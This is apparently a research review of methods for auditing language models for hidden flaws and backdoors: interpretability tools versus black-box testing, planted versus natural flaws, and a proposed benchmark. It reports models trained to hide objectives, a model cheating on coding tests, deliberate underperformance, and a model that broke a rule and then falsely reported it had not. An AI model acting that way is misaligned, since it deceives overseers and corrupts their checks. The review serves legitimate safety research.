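The researchers also scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled, almost all from models with the stricter concealment training. The researchers traced the flaw to a mistake in the training data and retrained the models before running the final experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. Reading the models' output was enough to find this flaw, although it was too common to count as subtle.

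### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some of the tools in AuditBench surfaced evidence of the planted behaviour without making the auditor more successful. This was partly because the auditor used them poorly. It never called the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could choose the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Much of the benefit of the batch tools came from having a second model write varied prompts so the auditor didn't have to.

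Tools also distracted the auditor. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of those runs its questions followed ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering led to confessions of faults the models did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

The hardest step was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoder features for this model referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly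 enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

Features could help a lot when the auditor followed up a clue. One model expressed scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government. Even here, it did better with activation oracles, succeeding in 14 runs, and with two of the batch tools, succeeding in 15.

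A more capable auditor might narrow this gap, since the evidence was sometimes available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to depend less on how a tool presents its results.

### When a model misdescribes itself

A tool that inspects a model's internals can look more useful than it is if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training models to explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

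Each of the 720 models is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, that answers yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the input describes a car with ten fields, such as its price, colour and year, and the answer is whether to buy it. The tree uses one to four of these fields. Some models are trained to add a true reason, which names the fields they use, and others to add a false one, which names fields the tree doesn't use.

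The auditor sees a model's answers to ten random inputs and, in most conditions, the output of one tool for those inputs. One language model proposes a rule, and a second applies it to the other 90 inputs. The scores below show how often the result matches the model's real answer:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
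| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but did harm when they were false. Attribution was the only internal method that helped consistently. It added roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false, and relevance patching, a refined version of the gradient, gave the larger gains. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another to produce an output, gave no reliable benefit.

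Attribution looks more useful for finding out what a rule depends on. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, a score that falls when the auditor names wrong fields or misses correct ones. Without explanations from the model, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. For the deepest trees, it raised F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by less than 4, mainly because the auditor could not work out the exact thresholds. An auditor looking for a flaw may not need the thresholds, since it could be enough to learn that a car-buying rule depends on colour.

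To explain why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each method's importance scores could be accounted for by two factors: whether a field belonged to the hidden rule, and which field it was. For relevance patching, the figures were 55.5% and 3.4%. For the logit lens, they were 2.3% and 46.8%. The logit lens mostly showed that the input had a brand and a colour, not whether the model used them. Neither factor accounted for much of the variation in the best-performing sparse autoencoder method's scores, which were no better than chance at picking out the fields in the rule.

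This supports the paper's conclusion that a tool helps when it tracks how the model reaches a decision, not just what information the model contains. The choice of autoencoder may also have mattered. Both benchmarks used existing autoencoders made for standard versions of the models, and these autoencoders may lack a feature for something that later training added.

The advantage of looking inside shrank as the auditor saw more example answers. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false. The auditor also could not choose its own inputs. If it could, it might change one field at a time and see which changes altered the answer, which would take ten extra queries for each starting input. A gradient covers every input field in one calculation, so it could have a larger advantage for a policy with thousands of fields, but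 Pando does not test this.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve on these methods for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, its best version beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points in accuracy, and the agent had found no new kind of internal signal.

### How much information a gain requires

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's answer to a new input X, D the example answers, V the model's explanation of itself and W the tool's output. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

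0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the average information, in nats, that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. The result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the more likely answer. Its accuracy can therefore rise by no more than the average amount by which the tool's output shifts the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits each shift to a constant times the square root of the information the output provides. The average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of their average, so the same limit holds for the average over all inputs.

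A gain of 4 points requires 0.04 ≤ √(I/2), so the information I must be at least 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 nats. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the tool, and that the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to 54% half the time and 46% the other half. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 54%, and the tool supplies 0.54 ln(0.54/0.5) + 0.46 ln(0.46/0.5) ≈ 0.0032 nats, almost exactly the minimum.

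That is less than half a percent of the information in a coin toss, so even a very weak internal signal could in principle produce gains as large as those in Pando. The bound is more useful for ruling out tools, because a tool that adds no information cannot improve a perfect predictor.

Real auditors are imperfect, which makes the measured gains harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers. It had no access to the models' internals, though it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a tree. It scored 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for relevance patching. Some of attribution's benefit may therefore have come from helping a language model make better use of the ten answers, which would not require 0.0032 nats of new information.

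### A hidden objective that human teams found

The best evidence on the other side comes from a game with human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its trainers would not want, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, and internal features helped.

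The game showed that skilled people with a range of methods can find a hidden objective, and that features can be part of a successful search. It did not measure how much worse the same teams would have done if they had spent all their time on black-box methods, so its result need not conflict with AuditBench and Pando, in which sparse autoencoders added little.

The type of model may also explain part of the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on invented documents from Marks and colleagues. In AuditBench, white-box tools clearly helped on average only with models that were trained on such documents and given the milder concealment training. The human teams may also have been better than a small language model at turning a suggestive feature into a precise hypothesis, a step at which AuditBench's auditor often failed.

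Testing behaviour has limits in such games too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such a model can give ordinary wrong answers, so its behaviour may look like a lack of ability.

Games played by human teams are also hard to use for comparing tools, because once a team has learned the answer, it cannot repeat the search without the features.

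## Whether planted flaws stand for real ones

AuditBench, Pando and the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran all used language models with planted flaws, because researchers can only mark an auditor's answer if they know the flaw. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) on thousands of examples about one subject, whereas natural flaws come from much larger and more varied training. If planting leaves traces that natural flaws lack, a method could do well in these tests but fail to find natural flaws. Testing on natural flaws avoids this problem, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in any large model. Researchers therefore can't count the flaws a method missed, and they may not be able to tell a surprising discovery from a false alarm.

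### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found these traces in 33 models with planted behaviours, such as treating false claims as true, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. They ran each finetuned model and its original on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts.

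Suppose the differences on three texts are (0.3, 0.1), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.3, 0). Their average is (0.3, 0), because effects that vary from text to text cancel out and the constant shift remains. The researchers converted this shift into words. They also added it to the model's activations and checked what the model wrote. One model had learned to express a love of cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the shift added, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

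An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the planted training as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Removing the shift made the models worse on data like their planted examples but better on unrelated data, so the researchers suspect overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, although some models then learned the planted behaviour less well.

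### Planting the same behaviour in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a flaw matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Six involved further training of a finished model on one of three kinds of data, which were conversations that showed the quirk, invented documents that contained it, and pairs of answers in which the preferred one showed it. They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they repeated the preference-training stage of the language model OLMo 2, whose training data are public, with some of the data altered. The model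 therefore learned the quirk alongside everything else it learns at that stage, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For example, the OLMo models trained to favour Italian food did so in 9–15% of answers about food, compared with 3% for the original model. AuditBench also found that results varied with the training method, but it did not control for the strength of the behaviour.

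The researchers then tested four interpretability methods: activation oracles, steering with the average activation difference, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. In the first test, the oracle described how the altered model's activations differed from the original's on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk then tried to guess it from these descriptions.

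Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The guesses were right much less often for the students, and for models that had learned the quirk during the repeated preference-training stage:

| Models examined with activation oracles | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained in the repeated preference-training stage | 10.8% |
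| All students of directly trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of finished models given preference training | 6.0% |
| Students of models from the repeated preference-training stage | 4.8% |

With steering, the more realistic training also gave the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk. But the logit lens detected the Italian-food quirk relatively well in the model from the repeated stage, so this training did not always make a quirk harder to find. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk either. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but replacing the data with newly generated examples of the same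 quirk made the quirk harder to find.

Sparse autoencoders did so poorly that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models had a larger share of relevant features than expected from noise.

These results are strong evidence that a score on one set of planted flaws can't be generalised to another, but weaker evidence about natural flaws. The students were hard to interpret, but that does not make them realistic. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted training data often have an unnatural style, which a student may not pick up because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers. The repeated preference-training stage is more realistic, but it is only one stage of training, and the models were too small for sophisticated misbehaviour. The methods also generally worked better with the original model for comparison, but an auditor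 of a newly developed model may have no version that differs from it only by the flaw.

### Scoring explanations of ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided planted flaws by investigating behaviour that models already had. Their procedure, called CHIVE, produces an answer key by experiment:

1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
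2. Have a second model flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new answers each time, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge assess whether the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only the well-supported investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the largest number the function could return. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had misled the model.

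The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds reduces the effect of chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two sets of 30 answers will typically differ by about 13 points, so a 50-point difference is very unlikely to occur by chance.

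Another language model then predicted whether each claim was true. It saw the original transcript and, in some conditions, could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. These are the AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With written descriptions | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
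| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The written descriptions come from the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also showed no benefit for a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when more tool calls were allowed.

The tools changed some predictions, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled. With the written descriptions, Opus became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one example, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because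 it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools had done better on planted behaviours because those behaviours stand out more. A planted interest in cats, for example, can show up in the activations when nothing in the prompt concerns cats. The cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the prompt, which anyone who reads the transcript can already see.

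However, the predictor knew the behaviour and the suspected cause, so the experiment tested whether tools help to judge a proposed cause, not whether they help to discover a flaw. Because the tools only read activations, the experiment did not include attribution, the one internal method that consistently helped in Pando. Every behaviour also appeared in at least 30% of answers to its prompt, so the results are weak evidence about behaviour that is rare even on the prompts that trigger it. For behaviour as common as that tested, an auditor could simply edit the prompt. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

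### Measuring how easily a model learns a behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a different kind of method on both planted and natural behaviours. They fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random fraction of the trainable parameters. If the model already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour, this should be enough to bring it out. They measure

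R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is the behaviour's score after training a fraction p of the parameters and e(1) is the score after training all of them. Suppose a model scores 60 after training 10% and 80 after training everything, so R is 0.75. If a comparison model scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.1, which suggests that only the first model already had the tendency.

The researchers planted five behaviours, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when a model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard techniques for provoking hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from versions without the flaw, but training 5% of the parameters could for all five behaviours. This method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. However, the researchers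 had chosen AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly.

The tests on natural behaviours used findings from other researchers. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and 15–25% of the trainable parameters were enough to bring this out in single answers. Two other models did not reach their full scores with that fraction. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. A large automated search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other behaviours.

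The method also worked on flaws that were not planted, which is encouraging. But a model might learn a behaviour quickly for reasons other than a hidden tendency. For example, claiming to have run code may be closer to a coding model's usual answers than recommending drugs is.

Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rates, and that it needs examples of the unwanted behaviour beforehand. It also doesn't reveal which situations trigger the behaviour. For now, it can only test for flaws that someone already suspects. The unknown error rates would matter more if it were used to test for many suspected flaws.

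### Natural flaws that developers examined from the inside

Developers have used internal analysis to study several natural flaws, but they often first noticed the flaw in the model's behaviour. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 after it had been seen switching languages. In five transcripts, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language it would switch to well before it began to use it. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

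Finding the faulty data is good confirmation of the cause, but an auditor may have been able to guess it without the internal descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older models and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 included the right one in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten.

Behavioural tests were also the first to show that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. The researchers supported this interpretation with attribution graphs, a form of circuit tracing.

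In a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions of the model's activations came closer to revealing something that its behaviour did not. The model used a macro (a reusable piece of code) after being told not to, then added a line saying that it had used none. The broken rule and the false line were both visible in its script, but only the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

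The researchers tested a similar interpretation by changing a model's activations, but they used Opus 4.6 and a toy task. A user asked for an odd number while the model's instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description of an activation so that it referred to a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This produced more odd numbers than a random change did. The result supports the claim that the method can capture hidden reasoning about rewards, but it does not confirm what Mythos Preview was doing.

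The best case for internal analysis is Opus 4.6's unspoken recognition of tests. To check their evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use, used steering to strengthen or weaken the model's sense of being tested, and rewrote tests to be more realistic. Each time, references to testing in the descriptions changed as predicted, even in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. They still could not directly observe what the model believed.

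*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows why such checks are needed. A version of the method that began its training with implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary version, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

Developers have also used internal features to search for problems without choosing a transcript first. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts in which features were unusually active, and found episodes of manipulation and attempts to bypass security. This search is closer to discovery than the other cases, but a model that only read the transcripts might have found the same episodes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with such a model,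 so it is generally unclear how much the internal tools added.

### Errors in both directions

If planted flaws are too easy to read from a model's internals, black-box testing would have an even larger advantage on real models than it had in AuditBench. Planted flaws can also be unusually strong, as they were in Adebayo and colleagues' image classifiers.

But planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones, because they are often narrower and stranger. A fixation on submarines in military discussions affects one subject and serves no wider purpose, whereas a tendency to deceive graders could affect many tasks. If an auditor examines 10 of 100 subject areas at random, the sample has a 10% chance of including a flaw confined to one area and about a 90% chance of including one that affects 20. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that sophisticated misbehaviour may have clearer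 internal representations than the mostly simple behaviours in their experiment. And AuditBench trained its models not to admit to their planted behaviours, whereas Opus 4.6 openly answered in the wrong language.

Researchers can't correct for these errors by lowering every score by the same amount, because the drop in accuracy from directly trained models to students in the oracle tests ranged from 5 to 55 percentage points, depending on the quirk, the underlying model and the training method.

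Using only natural flaws would introduce a different bias, because the only ones with known answers are those somebody has already found. Suppose a set of models has 50 common flaws and 50 rare ones, and ordinary testing finds 45 of the common ones and 5 of the rare ones. Common flaws would make up 90% of a benchmark built from these discoveries, but only half of all the flaws. The benchmark would mostly measure how well explanation methods find flaws that ordinary testing can already find.

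## An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could avoid part of this bias by having auditors submit sealed reports on policies before anyone knows their natural flaws, then scoring the reports as flaws come to light. They would also need to plant flaws, because otherwise they couldn't count what the auditors missed. No published experiment appears to combine both kinds of flaw with sound policies, several policy sizes and a fair comparison with behavioural testing, although earlier studies include most of these elements.

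### The closest existing test

The largest relevant test is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says the programme's evaluators built 19,264 models. About half had a backdoor, a planted flaw that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Contractors wrote software to estimate whether a model had one. The evaluators ran this software on hidden models, without internet access, so the contractors could not study the answers.

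The collection includes 1,912 reinforcement-learning policies. In one set, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding squares of lava, but walks into the lava if it sees five lava squares arranged in a cross. The pattern can occur by chance, so the flaw can appear without anyone tampering with the agent's view. In another set, a simulated wheeled robot drives at an obstacle when other moving objects flank or follow it.

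The two most successful approaches were weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which works backwards to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Weight analysis became less effective as models grew, while trigger inversion was more successful on larger models. But the tasks and model designs changed along with the sizes, so we can't tell from the programme how much size mattered. The task was also easier than flaw discovery, because the software only had to detect that a model had a backdoor, not describe it.

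### Building the policies

The main experiment would use language-model agents with about 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters that do simulated office work, such as answering email and editing files. All three sizes should share a design and training data, so that researchers can attribute differences in detection to size. Language-model agents are a good place to start because researchers can replay their episodes with few resources and many explanation tools already exist for them. A smaller version with simulated robots should follow, because Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one type of model often fail on another.

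Researchers would plant 96 different flaws, each at all three sizes, to make 288 flawed policies. The flaws would cover every combination of three frequencies, two levels of severity and four planting methods, with four flaws per combination. Using many different flaws is better than copying a few, because an auditor who can find one copy can probably find the others.

Each flaw would appear in one episode in 100, 1,000 or 10,000. It would be hard to train a policy to misbehave at random once in 10,000 episodes, so each flaw would depend on a rare situation. Suppose two folders have the same name in one episode in 9,000, and the policy deletes the wrong file in 90% of those episodes. The flaw then appears once in 10,000 episodes, but researchers can measure it with far fewer episodes by creating the situation on purpose.

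Half the flaws at each frequency would be minor, such as writing dates in the wrong format, and half would be serious, such as deleting the only backup. If the serious flaws were also the rarest, nobody could tell whether rarity or severity made them hard to find.

The four planting methods would be:

1. further training on examples of the flaw;
2. further training on documents that describe it;
3. altering some of the data in a repeat of an ordinary training stage;
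4. reinforcement learning with a reward that favours the flaw.

Szablewski and colleagues showed that the choice of method can determine how well an interpretability tool appears to work, so the experiment needs several methods. The third and fourth methods are closer to how natural flaws arise.

The flaws must also be about equally strong whichever method produced them. Szablewski and colleagues matched most of their variants to a reference model, so that each showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference rate. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and asked a language model to guess the quirk from ordinary answers. The quirk was too easy to detect in one group of models, so they left that group out of their main results.

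This matching matters because detection can depend heavily on a flaw's strength. In one TrojAI round, four detectors had AUROCs of 1.0 on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance.

### Including sound policies

Each flawed policy would be paired with a sound one that received the same amount of extra training on data without the flaw. Otherwise auditors could identify the flawed policy by detecting the extra training. The two policies should also score about the same on ordinary tests. False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because detectors flagged ordinary errors as backdoors.

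Nobody can be certain that the twins are sound, since ordinary training also produces flaws. For example, Reese and colleagues describe an unaltered image classifier that performed very differently on military facilities when the images were taken between 8 and 9 a.m. Radiologists have a similar problem confirming that a patient is healthy. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) describes a study of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and at least two years of follow-up without cancer confirmed that the other women were free of it. Researchers could likewise keep testing the twins for two years and reclassify any that turned out to have a flaw.

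The experiment would also include 60 policies from ordinary training runs, 20 of each size. Some would come from developers who had found a natural flaw but not published it. The flaw must be unpublished because an AI auditor might have read about a published one during its own training. Researchers would seal the audit reports on the other policies and compare them with the flaws that users and developers found over the next two years. Flaws found through long use would still tend to be the more noticeable ones, but they wouldn't be limited to those that testing found before release.

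### The cost an explanation must beat

Each auditor would work under one of four conditions:

- behavioural tests only;
- behavioural tests and attribution;
- behavioural tests and internal features, including written descriptions of activations;
- behavioural tests and a sham explanation taken from another policy.

All four would have the same total budget, so an auditor who uses an explanation would have less left for tests. Zhong and colleagues likewise gave every method the same queries.

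An auditor needs to watch about 3/p random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in a fraction p of episodes. If the flaw appears in one episode in 10,000, that means about 30,000 episodes, which would take 1,000 hours on a physical robot at two minutes each.

Suppose an episode costs three cents to run and read, and each audit has a budget of $90. An auditor who spends everything on random tests gets 3,000 episodes, with a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 flaw and a 26% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 flaw. If an explanation costs $30, only 2,000 episodes remain and the chances fall to 86% and 18%, so the explanation has to make up the difference. This budget suits the experiment because random testing will almost always trigger the most common flaws and usually miss the rarest, so the results can show where explanations help.

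*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method that learns to predict which situations make an agent fail, then tests those first. In two experiments, it found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. At those rates, it would need about 150 or 10 episodes instead of the 30,000. Random testing alone would therefore be too weak a baseline for judging explanations, so auditors in every condition should have access to this kind of adversarial search.

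Methods for language models can also estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, if six steps each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has occurred, the event has a one-in-a-million chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts many answers and devotes more computation to the beginnings that seem most likely to lead to the failure.

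Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations to choose those beginnings, so their method combines testing with internal analysis. In the experiment, it would belong in the group that uses internal features. But both these estimates and adversarial search require someone to define the failure first.

Some costs are hard to divide fairly among audits. Suppose fitting a sparse autoencoder to one size of policy costs $20,000. Divided among the 212 policies of that size in the experiment, it adds $94 to each audit, more than the rest of the audit's budget. A company that audits thousands of similar policies would pay much less for each, and one with a single policy would pay the full $20,000. Researchers should therefore report results with and without this cost.

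Tool builders would also need separate policies for practice. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, and Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors easily overfitted to the details of each round. The practice policies should contain different flaws from the main experiment, and none should come from the fourth planting method. The final test would then show whether the tools work on flaws planted by a training method their builders have not seen.

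### Why some explanations should be fake

An auditor with an explanation might do better for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, a list of features might encourage more varied tests even if the features came from the wrong policy. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most user studies compared explanations with no explanation, and discussed an earlier proposal to use uninformative explanations as the control instead. The proposal draws on a psychology experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also argues that having no explanation is a poor control, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will increase users' satisfaction.

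Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used this kind of control when they asked language models to judge how inaccurate a forecast of household energy use was. The models chose the right error range 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with one written for a different forecast. These differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one.

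In another test, the researchers corrupted some of the data, which made the forecasts unreliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one, because the explanations made misleading inputs sound sensible. Explanations might reassure auditors about a flawed policy in the same way, so the experiment should record auditors' confidence as well as their reports.

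In the sham condition, software would run the auditor's inputs through a sound policy of the same size, the donor, and return the donor's explanation in the usual format. Half the audits in this condition would use sham attributions and half would use sham features. The donor should be sound because features from a policy with a different flaw could lead the auditor to look for that flaw, which would make the real explanations look better than they are. Two policies of the same size have much in common, so a sham explanation will often be partly right. Comparing real and sham explanations therefore isolates what an explanation reveals about the audited policy in particular. For natural flaws, the donor must come from a separate training run that is unlikely to have produced the same flaw.

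### Requiring a prediction

Each auditor would receive a written specification of what the policy should do and submit one report. The report could state that the auditor found no flaw, or it could describe a situation, the wrong behaviour it causes and a change that should prevent it. The auditor would also give a probability that the policy is flawed. A wrong report would count as a false alarm, because a developer would have to investigate every reported flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, allowed ten guesses without penalty.

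Describing something in your own words is harder than choosing a description from a list. In one competition that Reese and colleagues describe, 100 people looked at reconstructed backdoor triggers and chose what each showed from eight options. A random guess would be right one time in eight, and the list could suggest the answer.

Another team, unaware of the condition, would then test the report's prediction. They would create the described situation in 30 episodes, make the proposed change in another 30 and compare how often the behaviour occurred. The prediction would succeed if the two rates differed by at least 50 percentage points, the threshold Karvonen and colleagues used for true claims. Sixty episodes would be enough even for a very rare flaw, because the auditor has specified how to trigger it. A report that "the policy sometimes mishandles files" would be too vague to test, because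 it doesn't specify a situation to create.

A correctly predicted behaviour might be harmless, so a panel that also doesn't know the condition would check whether the behaviour breaks the specification. A report would count as a detection if its prediction succeeds and it describes the planted flaw. If the prediction succeeds but the report describes some other violation, the auditor has found a natural flaw, which researchers would count separately. AuditBench did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an auditor could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. Counting natural flaws separately solves this problem.

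Researchers should set these rules before the audits begin. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends registering a study's plan publicly so that researchers cannot choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

### Choosing the auditors

Most auditors would be AI agents, because a fresh copy can examine the same policy under each condition without remembering the others. Auditing each of the 636 policies once under each of the four conditions would take 2,544 audits. At $90 each, they would cost about $229,000, plus the cost of training the policies. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations were far cheaper, but they began with a behaviour another model had already flagged.

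Human auditors should examine a smaller sample, since people may make better use of explanations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the usual difficulties. Its game had ten models, one auditing team and no repeat audits, so the researchers could not estimate detection rates. Some methods that examine model internals looked promising in later analysis, but by then the researchers knew which models were deliberately underperforming.

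Each person should audit each policy only once. Radiologists can often read the same images twice, and in *Robust breast cancer detection in mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis* (2019), readers waited at least four weeks between sessions. But an auditor would probably remember for much longer that a policy deletes backups. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) describes layouts for studies in which each reader sees only some of the cases. With 24 people and 48 policies, each person could audit eight policies, two under each of the four conditions. Four different people would then audit each policy, one under each condition. If half the policies were flawed, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, so the human results would mainly be a check on the AI results.

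The mammogram readers knew that the set contained more cancers than usual, but not what share. Auditors should be told similarly little about how many policies are flawed. If they knew that exactly half were flawed, they could use their reports on some policies to guess about the rest.

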